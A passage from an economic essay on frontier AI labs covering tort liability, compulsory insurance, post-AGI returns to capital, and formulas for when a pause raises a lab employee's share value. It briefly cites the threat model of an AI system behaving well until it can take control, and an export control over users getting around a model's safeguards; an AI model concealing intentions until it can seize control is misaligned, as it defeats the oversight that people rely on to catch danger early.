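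The $2 billion would fully account for the risk only if every such deployment led to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten did, the company would pay an average of $200 million per deployment, and courts would need to award $20 billion in each successful lawsuit to make up the difference.

The company's wealth limits these awards too. In the $1 trillion example, the expected harm to others is also $1 trillion, so a court that charged the lab for the whole risk after a near miss would bankrupt it. Even if a jury valued each life at only $1.25 million, far below the figures American regulators use, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone would justify $1 trillion in damages. Courts couldn't collect more for a greater risk. Still, the prospect of bankruptcy after any serious near miss might make a lab considerably more careful.

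American courts would have to change their practice first. Weil says they usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to set them at a large multiple of the compensation. In his example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation.

A bigger difficulty is that there may be no near miss before a catastrophe. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his method would not work for catastrophes that come without warning. An AI system might behave well until it could take control, and the first lawsuit would then come too late. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely, a problem Weil acknowledged in a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants courts to put most weight on accidents whose prevention would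 also reduce the larger risk. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, replies that such accidents may be hard to identify.

### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require labs to insure against the harm they might do. Labs have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 would have to pay a premium for $100,000 of cover, and seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses he would never have paid himself.

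With insurance, a company pays a fixed premium in advance instead of facing an uncertain bill after a disaster. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful if insurers can't. An insured company that pays the same premium however it behaves has less to lose from an accident.

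American nuclear power is the usual precedent. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), under the Price-Anderson Act commercial insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the nuclear companies collectively cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers losses above that. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends similar compulsory insurance for AI developers. Developers would be liable whether or not they had been careless, up to a cap set well above what they could pay themselves. He expects insurers to inspect the labs and study how disasters might happen, as nuclear insurers do.

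Weil objects to copying Price-Anderson because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for arbitrarily capable AI. He would instead require developers to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that could neither buy the insurance nor raise enough capital to do without it could not deploy the model. This requirement could stop a release, but if it applied only at deployment, it would not cover harm done by a model still inside the lab.

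No private insurer can cover extinction. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes a limit on the insurer's possible losses among the standard conditions for insuring a risk. Trout puts the total financial reserves of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so the $20 trillion disaster would bankrupt them all. Insurers also have limited liability, and if everyone died they would never have to pay. A competitive insurer would therefore charge nothing for the risk of extinction. Its inspections might still help if the precautions that prevent a survivable disaster also make extinction less likely. Trout thinks we should expect this wherever the two risks are related.

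For uninsurable risks, Trout proposes that the government charge labs a fee in advance, based on how much risk they create, and spend the money on research to reduce it. He describes this as effectively a tax when the risk is extinction. Charging in advance avoids having to collect afterwards. In the $1 trillion example, the correct fee would be $1 trillion, and the lab would abandon the step. But somebody would have to estimate the 5% risk, and no record of past claims could show whether the estimate was right. Weil reasonably points out that any policy to reduce AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly.

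Governments can also act beforehand by making safety measures a condition of doing the work, which is one of the remedies Shavell lists. A compulsory pause is a strict version of this. Existing law puts much less pressure on shareholders. California's 2025 frontier AI law does not focus on liability and limits financial penalties to $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*), which is a millionth of the value of the lab in the example.

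### The staff would die too

People at the labs have reason to fear extinction regardless of legal liability, because it would kill them and their families. This is a good reason to doubt that they would accept a 5% chance of extinction for a 10% rise in the share price. Trout similarly criticizes the judgment-proof model for leaving out everything people care about besides money. He doubts that Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

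However, the example employee's restraint comes from wanting to live, and she would have it without the shares. A colleague who does the same job but owns no shares would also die in an extinction, so he has just as much reason to prevent one. Doubling the employee's stake would double what she could gain from a successful gamble, but it wouldn't make her want to live twice as much. She can put a figure on her own survival when she judges a pause, but she should keep it separate from the value of her shares.

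Wanting to live also gives her no reason to prevent a disaster that kills only other people. If the $20 trillion of harm fell mostly on a distant country, she would lose her shares but go on living. She would then have a reason to count the harm beyond her own loss only if she cared about the victims.

### Owners of one company and owners of many

An investor with shares in thousands of companies may lose money when one of them harms the others. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of the $1 trillion lab, worth $10 billion, and 1% of every other listed company. The risky step adds $450 million to the average value of its lab shares. If a quarter of the $20 trillion of harm falls on the other companies, the fund loses another $50 billion in the bad outcome, or $2.5 billion on average. The step therefore costs the fund about $2 billion on average, so the fund should vote against it. It should still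 vote against it if only 5% of the harm falls on the other companies.

Diversified investors also tend to own shares in several AI companies. If one lab pauses and its customers move to a rival, investors who own shares in both recover some of their losses. They still have no financial reason to care about harm that doesn't affect their investments, such as deaths in a country where they own nothing.

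The example employee has no such portfolio. Damage to other companies barely affects her wealth, and she gains nothing if a rival benefits from her lab's pause. But she has more reason than the pension fund to fear the ruin of her own company. The risky step would bring her $450,000 on average, but with a 5% chance of losing almost everything. If she has $500,000 in savings and values each doubling of her wealth equally, a common assumption in economics, the step would be as bad for her as losing about $670,000 for certain, and she would reject it.

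Her caution would also protect other people when an accident threatened both them and the company. But she would be just as cautious about an ordinary bankruptcy, and once her stake was gone, her shares would give her no reason to limit the damage. Diversified investors would have such a reason, but they have little power at Anthropic, where the founders hold a narrow majority of the general vote.

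## Whether capital would be worth more after AGI

The calculations so far assume that the example employee's stake will keep its current value of $10 million if nothing goes wrong. If capital matters more after AGI, the stake might be worth many times as much.

### How owners might pull ahead for good

The writer L Rudolf L made this argument in December 2024, and The Intelligence Curse, a later series of essays, has a tighter version. "Labour" here means human effort, mental or physical, that produces something of value. "Capital" means things like factories, data centres and software, and also the money that can pay for them. The argument supposes that AI can do almost all paid work better or more cheaply than people can. It then goes roughly like this:

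1. Companies stop paying people for most work and pay for computing power and machines instead.
2. Money gets better at buying results. At present, a rich person who wants a scientific breakthrough has to find a brilliant researcher, recognise her talent and persuade her to take the job. Once an AI system is that good, anyone who can afford the computing power can run copies of it.
3. Most people lose their main source of income and also their main source of influence, because nobody needs their work.
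4. Talented people without money lose their usual ways of getting rich or powerful. An investor could fund hundreds of start-ups run by AI systems and never need a human founder.
5. Governments don't level things out. Here the argument leans on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that the large reductions of the past all came from total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics.
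6. Whoever owned a lot of capital when AI replaced labour keeps that lead and can leave it to their children.

Lab staff would benefit greatly if capital became worth more after AGI. In one passage of The Intelligence Curse, a person in the future explains why somebody is powerful by saying, "oh, my uncle was technical staff at OpenAI".

L Rudolf L later added a note to the original essay clarifying that "capital" was meant to include factories and data centres as well as money, and that the main worry was that society would have less reason to care about people. Many readers had thought the essay was about saving money or the gap between rich and poor people. Governments have had a practical interest in healthy, educated citizens because a strong economy needed them. If AI does the work, that interest weakens. A private fortune would protect a lab employee from some of the consequences,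 but it wouldn't restore governments' interest in their citizens.

### The elasticity of substitution

Step 1 depends on how easily capital can replace labour. Economists divide a country's income into what people earn by working and what owners earn from capital. Capital's share in rich countries has historically been between 20% and 40%, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

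The elasticity of substitution measures how much companies change their mix of capital and labour when the relative cost of the two changes. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) gives the example of wages rising 10% relative to the cost of equipment. If companies respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2.

Write K for the amount of capital, L for the amount of labour and σ for the elasticity. If σ stays constant, then

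capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K ÷ L)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

where c is a constant. When σ is above 1 the exponent is positive, so adding capital raises capital's share of income. When σ is below 1 the exponent is negative and the share falls. The table starts from a capital share of one third:

| Capital per worker | Capital's share if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 33% | 33% | 33% |
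| 4 times as much | 11% | 33% | 50% |
| 100 times as much | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| 10,000 times as much | 0.005% | 33% | 98% |

In the row for four times as much capital, an elasticity of 2 means each unit of capital earns half as much as before relative to an hour of work. Because there are four times as many units, capital's total income doubles relative to labour's. With an elasticity of 0.5, each unit's relative earnings fall to a sixteenth, so capital's total income falls to a quarter of its previous level relative to labour's.

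An owner can earn less even when capital's share of income rises. In the example with an elasticity of 2 and 100 times the capital, output per worker rises 16-fold and wages quadruple, but the return on each unit of capital falls by 60%. An owner who spent all her income would end up poorer, while workers and people who kept investing would gain. These figures assume unchanged technology, but AI would presumably make capital more productive as well.

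Most evidence so far puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robustly that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. He explains that a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that rich families' capital tends to pile up and make inequality worse indefinitely. Trammell thinks Piketty was wrong about the past, because extra capital made workers scarcer relative to capital and raised their wages. He expects AI and robots to remove this check, because they can put the extra capital to use without more workers.

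Trammell expects extreme inequality, which he measures with the Gini coefficient. This is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The American figure is now 0.42, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. He thinks the coefficient could reach about 0.95 if nearly all income came from capital, and then keep rising because the rich tend to save more and earn better returns. He advises anyone who wants a noticeable share of that economy and isn't already among the world's richest people to start accumulating wealth early, take unusual risks and get into private AI companies. He adds that someone who follows this advice will probably go bust.

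### Whether capital's share could approach 100%

Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income a good deal, but he objects to the claim that labour's share will fall to zero. He thinks that could happen in only two ways. Capital and labour could become perfect substitutes, so that people have no advantage in any task, or capital could accumulate without limit, which requires the return on it to stay high enough forever.

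The return is high enough if it covers depreciation, the loss of value as equipment wears out or becomes outdated, and leaves savers perhaps 3% to 5% a year for waiting. Suppose a country's capital is worth three years of its income and earns a third of that income, so it returns about 11% a year before depreciation. With an elasticity of 2 and no new technology, adding capital pushes the return down towards 3.7%, but never below it. If owners need 9%, with 5% for depreciation and 4% for waiting, they will stop adding capital per worker once it has roughly doubled, and capital's share of income will settle at about 41%.

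For accumulation to continue forever in this example, AI would have to make capital about two and a half times as productive, which would raise the floor above 9%. But as Albrecht points out, fast progress also makes equipment obsolete sooner. If AI hardware lost a fifth of its value each year, owners would need a 24% return, and capital would have to be about six and a half times as productive. A shortage of land or energy would be another obstacle.

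Trammell expects returns to be many times higher than 5% once robot factories can build more robot factories. Nobody has good evidence about this, because no economy has worked that way. But the employee could gain even if capital's share of income stays well below 100%. In the middle scenario Albrecht describes, it rises to 50%, 60% or even 70%, which would already be an enormous shift towards owners. The more important uncertainty for her is whether her lab would be among the winners.

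### Whether the labs would capture the gains

Some kinds of capital would probably do much better than others. Trammell expects ordinary houses to do badly because they don't help make computers or robots. He expects start-ups built around AI to do best, which would favor the shares that lab employees own.

A lab is an unusual kind of capital, though, because its most valuable possessions are its models and its lead over rivals, and it gets much of its computing power from other companies. If several labs had equally good models, competition for customers could push prices close to the cost of running the models. Most of the benefit would then go to customers, and some to chipmakers and electricity producers.

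Suppose the example lab, worth $1 trillion today, eventually sells $5 trillion of AI work a year and investors value it at 20 times its yearly profit. If it keeps 30% of sales as profit, it is worth $30 trillion and the employee's $10 million becomes $300 million. If competition cuts the margin to 2%, it is worth $2 trillion and she has $20 million. Both figures ignore any new shares the lab issues to pay for computing power, which would shrink her stake.

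OpenAI's changing limits on returns give some idea of what its leaders expected. In 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could receive returns up to a cap of at most 100 times the investment. Anything above the cap would go to the controlling nonprofit. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, so the successor company can pay unlimited returns (*OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*).

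*Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* quotes Sam Altman's explanation that the cap no longer made sense "in a world of many great AGI companies". If there are many such companies, removing the cap may be worth less to staff than it sounds, because competition between them would hold down profits.

Once intelligence is cheap, land, minerals and energy could become the scarce resources, and their owners might collect much of the income. Trammell estimates that natural resources earn about 5% of world income and sees few signs of that share rising. He thinks the share could stay low for a long time but would presumably approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the planet.

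Permission to operate can also be scarce. In June 2026, Anthropic fought an export control that covered Fable 5, one of its most powerful models. Officials had imposed the control because they feared that users could get around the model's safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* describes how awkward it is to prepare a share sale at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion with a key product off the market. A government that can take a model off the market can demand a lot in exchange for letting a lab sell it.

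High returns on other investments could lower share prices too. A dollar of profit ten years from now is worth about 61 cents today at an interest rate of 5%, but about 7 cents at 30%. Trammell expects companies to pay larger dividends after AGI but accepts that share prices may fall.

### Whether owners could keep their claims

A share is a legal claim on a company, and that claim could become worthless even as the company's machines become more valuable than ever. This has already happened several times for reasons unrelated to AI.

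After the Cuban revolution, Fidel Castro's government took over American-owned sugar mills, refineries and utilities. An American commission later certified nearly 6,000 claims for the losses, worth about $1.9 billion before interest. The largest, about $268 million, belonged to the Cuban Electric Company. Its power stations went on producing electricity that Cuba still needed, but the Cuban government has never paid the claims.

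After Mexico nationalised its oil industry in 1938, it paid American companies about $24 million plus interest under a 1942 settlement, a small fraction of what they said their property was worth. Much of the dispute was over oil still in the ground, which Mexico held had never belonged to the companies. A government taking over a lab might similarly argue that it owed shareholders for the data centres and the existing business, but not for the future profits of AGI, which are most of what the employee would be hoping for.

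Lab shareholders might fare better, because both governments were mostly taking property from foreigners, whereas American pension funds and millions of American voters own shares in technology companies. Countries that want investment also have to treat investors reasonably well, and Trammell expects them to compete harder for it after AGI because capital will move between countries more easily. But a lab that came to dominate the economy would be unusually tempting to seize. Porcaro thinks other AI companies that concentrate control in a few hands are as exposed to a cheap takeover as Anthropic is, including OpenAI, whose nonprofit owns 26% of the company but appoints the whole board.

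### Redistribution after AGI

A government could leave the employee's shares alone and tax what they earn. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the main proposals for sharing the gains, largely by how much control each gives ordinary people over capital:

- A universal basic income gives everyone cash.
- A sovereign wealth fund buys capital for the state, which votes the shares and distributes the dividends.
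- Universal basic capital gives each citizen assets, such as shares in an index fund, and may restrict their sale.
- In an extreme version, citizens also get switches that can shut down some of the machines, to replace the power that workers have when they strike.

People who prefer the later items on this list worry that a basic income would depend on the goodwill of a state that no longer needed its citizens' work. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour it doesn't consider very valuable, above all the elderly. This is only partly encouraging, since pensioners vote, most of them used to work, and their children still do.

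The history in *The Great Leveler* doesn't contradict this. Governments have rarely made wealth much more equal in peacetime, but many have prevented destitution for decades. These precedents are therefore better evidence for a guaranteed minimum than for equality. The minimum also might not reach non-citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* notes that even the United States would find it hard to extend a basic income to them, which could matter to lab staff there on visas.

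Taxing capital might get harder. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so she puts all new investment in the other. Trammell calculates that the low-tax country would have twice as much of her capital after around a decade if the return is 5% a year, and after one year if it is 100%. Being able to shift investment abroad protects companies better than it protects an American employee, who owes American tax on her gains wherever she lives.

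If her stake grew to $300 million, a 90% tax would leave her with $30 million, three times what she has now. If it grew only to $20 million, the same tax would leave her with $2 million, less than she has now. Heavy redistribution could therefore turn a modest gain into a loss but still leave her richer after a very large one.

Anthropic might also decide to share the gains, since as a public benefit corporation it does not exist only to enrich its shareholders. Porcaro points to a warning in the company's filing that its trust may use its powers against shareholders' economic interests. An employee who believes in the mission might be delighted if the gains were shared, but she could not also count that money as her own.

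### OpenAI's warning about money

OpenAI told its investors that even a successful investment might not be worth much to them. In the operating agreement of its for-profit company, it advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and said that "it may be difficult to know what role money will play" after AGI, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

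The warning is partly a legal precaution. OpenAI's duty to a nonprofit came before profit, so it had good reason to lower investors' expectations. Investors were not put off. When NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* reported on the warning, SoftBank was leading a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, and the company's reported valuation has since more than quadrupled.

Money would almost certainly still exist in some form. The Intelligence Curse argues that abundance would be finite, so someone would have to allocate it, and prices are one way to do that. It is less clear how much extra money would improve a person's life. If food, medicine and comfortable housing became very cheap, the employee could live very well on a small part of her stake. The rest would be useful mainly for things that stay scarce, such as the best coastal land, political influence, or large projects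 of her own. How much of these she could get would depend on her wealth relative to other people's, so if everyone's wealth rose 30-fold, she could buy no more coastal land than before.

### What a more valuable stake implies for a pause

If AGI would make the employee's stake 30 times as valuable, she would have 30 times as much to lose both from a catastrophe and from her lab falling behind. The higher value therefore makes the decision about a pause more important to her without favouring either side, though people usually use it as an argument against pausing. Cutting the chance of extinction from 10% to 8% is worth $200,000 to her if her stake will pay $10 million, and $6 million if it will pay $300 million. A pause that costs the lab 5% of its value costs her $500,000 in the first case and $15 million in the second, before allowing for the risk of extinction.

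The argument for haste rests on the idea that labs' relative positions will become permanent after AGI. In most industries, a company that falls a year behind can hope to catch up. But if the first lab to reach AGI can use it to improve faster than everyone else, a rival that delays by a year may lose its place permanently. This is an argument against a unilateral pause but not a coordinated one, in which the employee's lab would keep its place. Delay also postpones any benefits of AGI, but this affects everyone, whether or not they own shares.

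The stake's high value also depends mostly on the assumption that one lab will win. If many AGI companies were competing, falling a year behind would probably be less disastrous, but there would also be less profit to make. A person can't consistently value the stake at $300 million, which assumes a single winner, and also think it safe to come second, which assumes many competitors. If one lab did win, governments would also have more reason to seize it than any other lab.

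### Wanting wealth and fearing to be left without it

People can have different reasons for accepting the argument that capital will matter more after AGI. One person may want as large a share of the future as possible, perhaps to give away or to influence what happens. Another may fear that her work will be worth nothing and that she will have nothing else to live on.

Addressing the fear takes much less money. At a 4% return, $10 million brings in $400,000 a year, and even a tenth of it brings in $40,000. If returns after AGI are as high as Trammell expects, a smaller sum would do. If each doubling of wealth is equally valuable, as is commonly assumed, falling from $10 million to $100,000 (between six and seven halvings) would hurt more than rising to $300 million (almost five doublings) would help. Someone with this fear should therefore care more about keeping a reasonable amount than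 about being on the winning side, and a reliable basic income would remove much of her fear. Some investors may buy AI shares as insurance against losing their wages.

A coordinated pause should appeal to an employee who expects ownership to matter more than work after AGI, since it would postpone the day when her work loses its value and give her more years of high pay in which to save. It should appeal even more to a recent recruit with a large salary but few vested shares, because he has less capital and so more use for the extra time.

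Someone who wants the largest possible share of the world's wealth has no such reason to welcome delay. That wealth is roughly $500 trillion, so $10 million is about one fifty-millionth of it, and only a lab that pulls far ahead of its rivals could make that fraction much bigger.

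## Whether a pause raises or lowers the value of a stake

A pause may make the example employee's shares more likely to pay something, but it also delays the payoff and may shrink it. Whether she gains overall depends on five quantities:

- p0 is the chance of catastrophe without a pause.
- p1 is the chance of catastrophe with one.
- T is how many years the pause delays the payoff.
- r is the yearly discount rate, roughly the return she could expect from other investments of similar risk.
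- s is the retained value, the fraction of the lab's value in good outcomes that it keeps after pausing, given what rivals do.

Suppose for now that the shares pay nothing after a catastrophe and V in every other outcome. Without a pause, the stake is worth (1 − p0) × V on average. With a pause, the good outcome is more likely, but it pays sV and arrives T years later, so the stake is worth

(1 − p1) × sV ÷ (1 + r)^T

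The pause therefore raises the value of the stake only if

(1 − p1) ÷ (1 − p0) > (1 + r)^T ÷ s

The left side is the improvement in her chance of a good outcome, and the right side is the cost of delay and lost value. V appears on neither side, so the size of her stake doesn't affect whether a pause raises or lowers its value.

Rearranging the formula gives the break-even risk reduction, the fall in the chance of catastrophe at which she neither gains nor loses:

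(1 − p0) × ((1 + r)^T ÷ s − 1)

### Three pauses

Take her 10% chance of catastrophe and a discount rate of 10%.

To raise the value of a stake, a one-year pause that costs the lab none of its value (s = 1) has to cut the risk by more than nine-tenths, to below 1%, because 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99.

A three-month pause with s = 1 is much easier to justify. Waiting three months lowers the stake's value by about 2.4%, so the pause raises its value overall if it brings the risk below about 7.8%.

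If the same three-month pause costs the lab a fifth of its value (s = 0.8), it can't raise the value of her stake. To break even, the pause would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by 25 percentage points, but the risk is only 10% to begin with. Even if the pause made catastrophe impossible, her stake would be worth $7.8 million on average, compared with $9 million without a pause.

The table shows how far the risk must fall under other assumptions:

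| Pause | p0 = 10%, r = 10% | p0 = 10%, r = 3% | p0 = 25%, r = 10% | p0 = 25%, r = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, s = 1 | below 1.0% | below 7.3% | below 17.5% | below 22.8% |
| Three months, s = 1 | below 7.8% | below 9.3% | below 23.2% | below 24.4% |
| Three months, s = 0.8 | cannot pay | cannot pay | below 4.0% | below 5.6% |

An employee who puts the risk of advanced AI going badly at 25% could gain financially from a pause that costs a fifth of the lab's value, but only if the pause removed more than four-fifths of that risk. A lower discount rate greatly improves the financial case for a long pause but only slightly improves it for a short one.

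With a 10% risk and a 10% discount rate, no pause longer than about 13 months can raise the value of her stake, even if it removes all the risk and the lab loses nothing. At a 3% discount rate, the limit is about three and a half years. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That delay is far too long to raise the value of her stake. But at a 10% discount rate, a shareholder who puts the risk at 75%, a figure the group has used in a worked example, would gain financially from a 13-year delay that cut the risk to below about 14%.

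Investors in a company as risky as a frontier lab probably want an annual return of 10% or more. They could want more during a unilateral pause, because rivals might reach AGI first and push up returns on other investments. If they wanted 30% a year, a three-month pause would have to bring the risk below 3.9% to raise the value of a stake. A coordinated pause would delay AGI for everyone, so returns should stay closer to today's.

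A pause may delay the payoff by less than its own length. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University assumes that a lab's computing power quadruples in a year whether or not it does research. After a year's pause, the lab could therefore follow its planned development path using an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it used half, it would move faster than planned and make up some of the lost time.

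### How much risk a pause removes

A pause in training does little good unless researchers use the time to make later models safer, and nobody has measured how much safer a month of research would make them. Gan calls this the number that proposals to slow down depend on. In his scenario, a lab that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger of later models in 2.9 months. He derived this figure from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime could cut a 75% risk to about 40%, so it is a guess, but useful for trying out the formula.

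If all the labs paused for three months, they could move the computing power they use for building better models into safety research and go on serving customers. On Gan's figures, this would cut the employee's risk from 10% to about 5.9%, ignoring any danger from models already in use. If the labs kept all their value, her stake would gain about $190,000. If they stopped building better models but did no more safety research than usual, the risk would fall to 7.8% and she would roughly break even.

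Now suppose that only her lab pauses, and that it and two rivals each account for a third of the risk. The total risk then falls only to about 8.6%, which isn't enough to raise the value of her stake, even if her lab loses no customers, staff or ground to its rivals. The pause might raise it if the lab published its safety findings and its rivals used them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from the labs' side. In the model, three labs choose how fast to develop AI, and each maximises the product of its chance of surviving, a discount for delay, and its expected earnings. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. Another month of delay is worthwhile for the labs acting together if it removes monthly risks that add up to 0.25%, but a lab acting alone requires 8.3%, 33 times as much.

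Of the 8.3-point difference, 7.5 points come from the chance that a rival will take the lead, 0.5 from each lab bearing only part of the risk that its speed creates, and 0.25 from discounting. These figures assume that development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. When Gan assumes 25%, the lone lab requires 1.7%, about seven times the joint figure.

One lab slowing down alone also reduces the risk by less than all three slowing down together. If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow down a little too, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three slow to that pace. Staff who signed a 2026 petition for an international slowdown accept that no lab can realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

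### What determines the retained value

Gan's model can also give a rough estimate of s. In the model, half of the industry's value is a prize that goes to one lab, and the three labs share the rest equally. A lab level with its rivals has a one-in-three chance of the prize. If it falls three months behind, its chance drops to about 29% and it keeps about 93% of its expected value. If it falls a year behind, its chance drops to 17% and it keeps about 75%.

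With s at 0.93, a three-month pause would raise the value of the employee's stake only if it brought the risk below 0.9%, which a lab could hardly do alone. But this estimate of s is weak. Gan had no data on how much a lead is worth, so he chose the value that would make labs race despite a 75% risk, which only a very valuable lead would do. If full speed carries a 25% risk, a much less valuable lead would explain the race, and the same method gives an s of about 0.99 after three months and 0.96 after a year.

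A lab that starts with a lead can stop for longer without falling behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to copy as it gets closer. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. Competing American labs are probably closer to the second case, since several can buy computing power on a huge scale.

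Customers may matter more to a lab's share price than its technical ranking. A company that has built its software around a paused lab's models may not switch to a rival whose models are a few months better. Others can switch almost immediately, and new customers, on whom most of the share price depends, can choose whichever model is best when they sign up. In a coordinated pause, no rival releases a better model, so a lab should lose few customers by pausing.

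A pause can also raise s by preventing disasters that people would survive. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an accident that leads governments to restrict every lab and cuts the value of her lab by 40%. If a pause halves that chance, it raises the lab's expected value in outcomes without a catastrophe by about 2%. A coordinated three-month pause would then raise the value of her stake if it brought the risk of catastrophe below 9.7%. Without the benefit of fewer accidents, it would have to bring that risk below 7.8%. Shareholders might therefore gain from a short pause that barely reduced the risk of extinction but made survivable accidents less likely.

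How much value a stake keeps in a coordinated pause depends on whether the others really stop. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheater can catch up. In Gan's model of two countries, the follower needs 12 months to catch the leader at the start of a pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. In the main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. Labs in the same country might find it easier to check on each other, but they would have the same problem.

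The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so it is not a coordinated pause in this sense. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model.

On these estimates, most unilateral pauses would lower the value of her shares. A lab that pauses alone loses some of its value and removes only part of the risk, and if the risk is 10%, even a small loss can outweigh the gain from reducing it. A short coordinated pause can raise the value of her shares if the labs use the time well and can check on each other.

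### Staff who might leave

A lab that pauses could lose the people it needs to resume. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that labs may refuse to pause because they fear this. The post assumes that labs have hardly any plans for a pause, and its author admits to knowing almost nothing about how the labs run internally.

A pause would be hardest on the researchers who build more capable models. They tend to have high status and long-standing connections in the company, so they could organise opposition, as OpenAI's staff did when the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. They could also take their skills and inside knowledge to a lab that hadn't paused. The paused lab would then lose ground faster, which would lower s in the formula, and the rival might reach dangerous capabilities sooner, which would raise p1.

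The post recommends making a pause less painful for these people. A lab could warn them early, perhaps with an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause. It could keep an up-to-date plan for reassigning them, offer paid time off, and encourage a culture in which people expect to make some sacrifices for safety. It could also agree with other labs to pause together.

The post doesn't discuss shares, but one reply says labs should pay staff mainly in money that would keep its value in a pause, since a claim on future profits would lose much of its value. Another suggests that labs buy back shares their staff already hold. Either step would reduce an employee's loss from a unilateral pause but also reduce her gain from a coordinated one.

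Other replies disagree about how hard a pause would be to organise:

- One points out that Anthropic's safety policy at the time already committed the company to plan its finances for a pause in training.
- One suggests being ready to move everyone to safety work. Another doubts that a large company could switch so suddenly, but favours planning for it, perhaps by giving each employee a "pause role" in advance. A third answers that software companies reorganise all the time, and that the people who run servers or clean data could carry on much as before.
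- One expects governments to take over the labs and forbid researchers to leave, then press ahead for military reasons. Another thinks the United States might prefer an enforceable pause that preserved a small lead.
- The most pessimistic reply says that experienced researchers are scarce only because few people have had access to enough computing power. Rivals could train new ones, and eventually AI could replace them.

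In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios. If AI can do most of the research as well, losing staff will hurt a paused lab less, but keeping them will also do less to stop a rival from catching up.

### The employee's own life

So far the employee has counted only her shares. If the 10% is her chance of dying in a catastrophe, a pause is also worth something to her because it makes her more likely to live.

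Economists measure what a lower risk of death is worth using the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the official US figure for 2025, according to the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year. At this rate, each percentage point that a pause cuts from the risk of death is worth $142,000 to an average American.

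The employee would probably pay more, because she is richer. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, estimates that the remaining life of an average American is worth about 180 years of average consumption (Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). If the employee spends a 4% return on her $10 million, she consumes $400,000 a year, and her remaining life is worth $72 million by the same multiple. At that value, she would give up about $720,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, though she couldn't pay the full $72 million to avoid certain death.

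Adding her life to the calculation greatly reduces how much safety a pause has to buy:

| Pause, with p0 = 10% and r = 10% | Shares alone | Shares and a life worth $14.2 million | Shares and a life worth $72 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months, s = 0.93 | 9.1 points | 3.6 points | 1.0 points |
| Three months, s = 0.8 | impossible | 8.9 points | 2.5 points |
| One year, s = 0.75 | impossible | impossible | 3.6 points |

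In the earlier example, a three-month pause by her lab alone removed about 1.4 points of risk. With her life valued at $72 million, that reduction outweighs the loss on her shares if the lab keeps 93% of its value, but not if it keeps 80%. The coordinated pause removed about 4.1 points, which outweighs the loss in either case.

### Why rich people should be more cautious

The $72 million figure assumes that the value of life rises in proportion to consumption. It may rise faster, because extra money does less for someone who already has a lot. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows how much this matters.

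In Jones's model, γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much. For γ above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, however much a person consumes.

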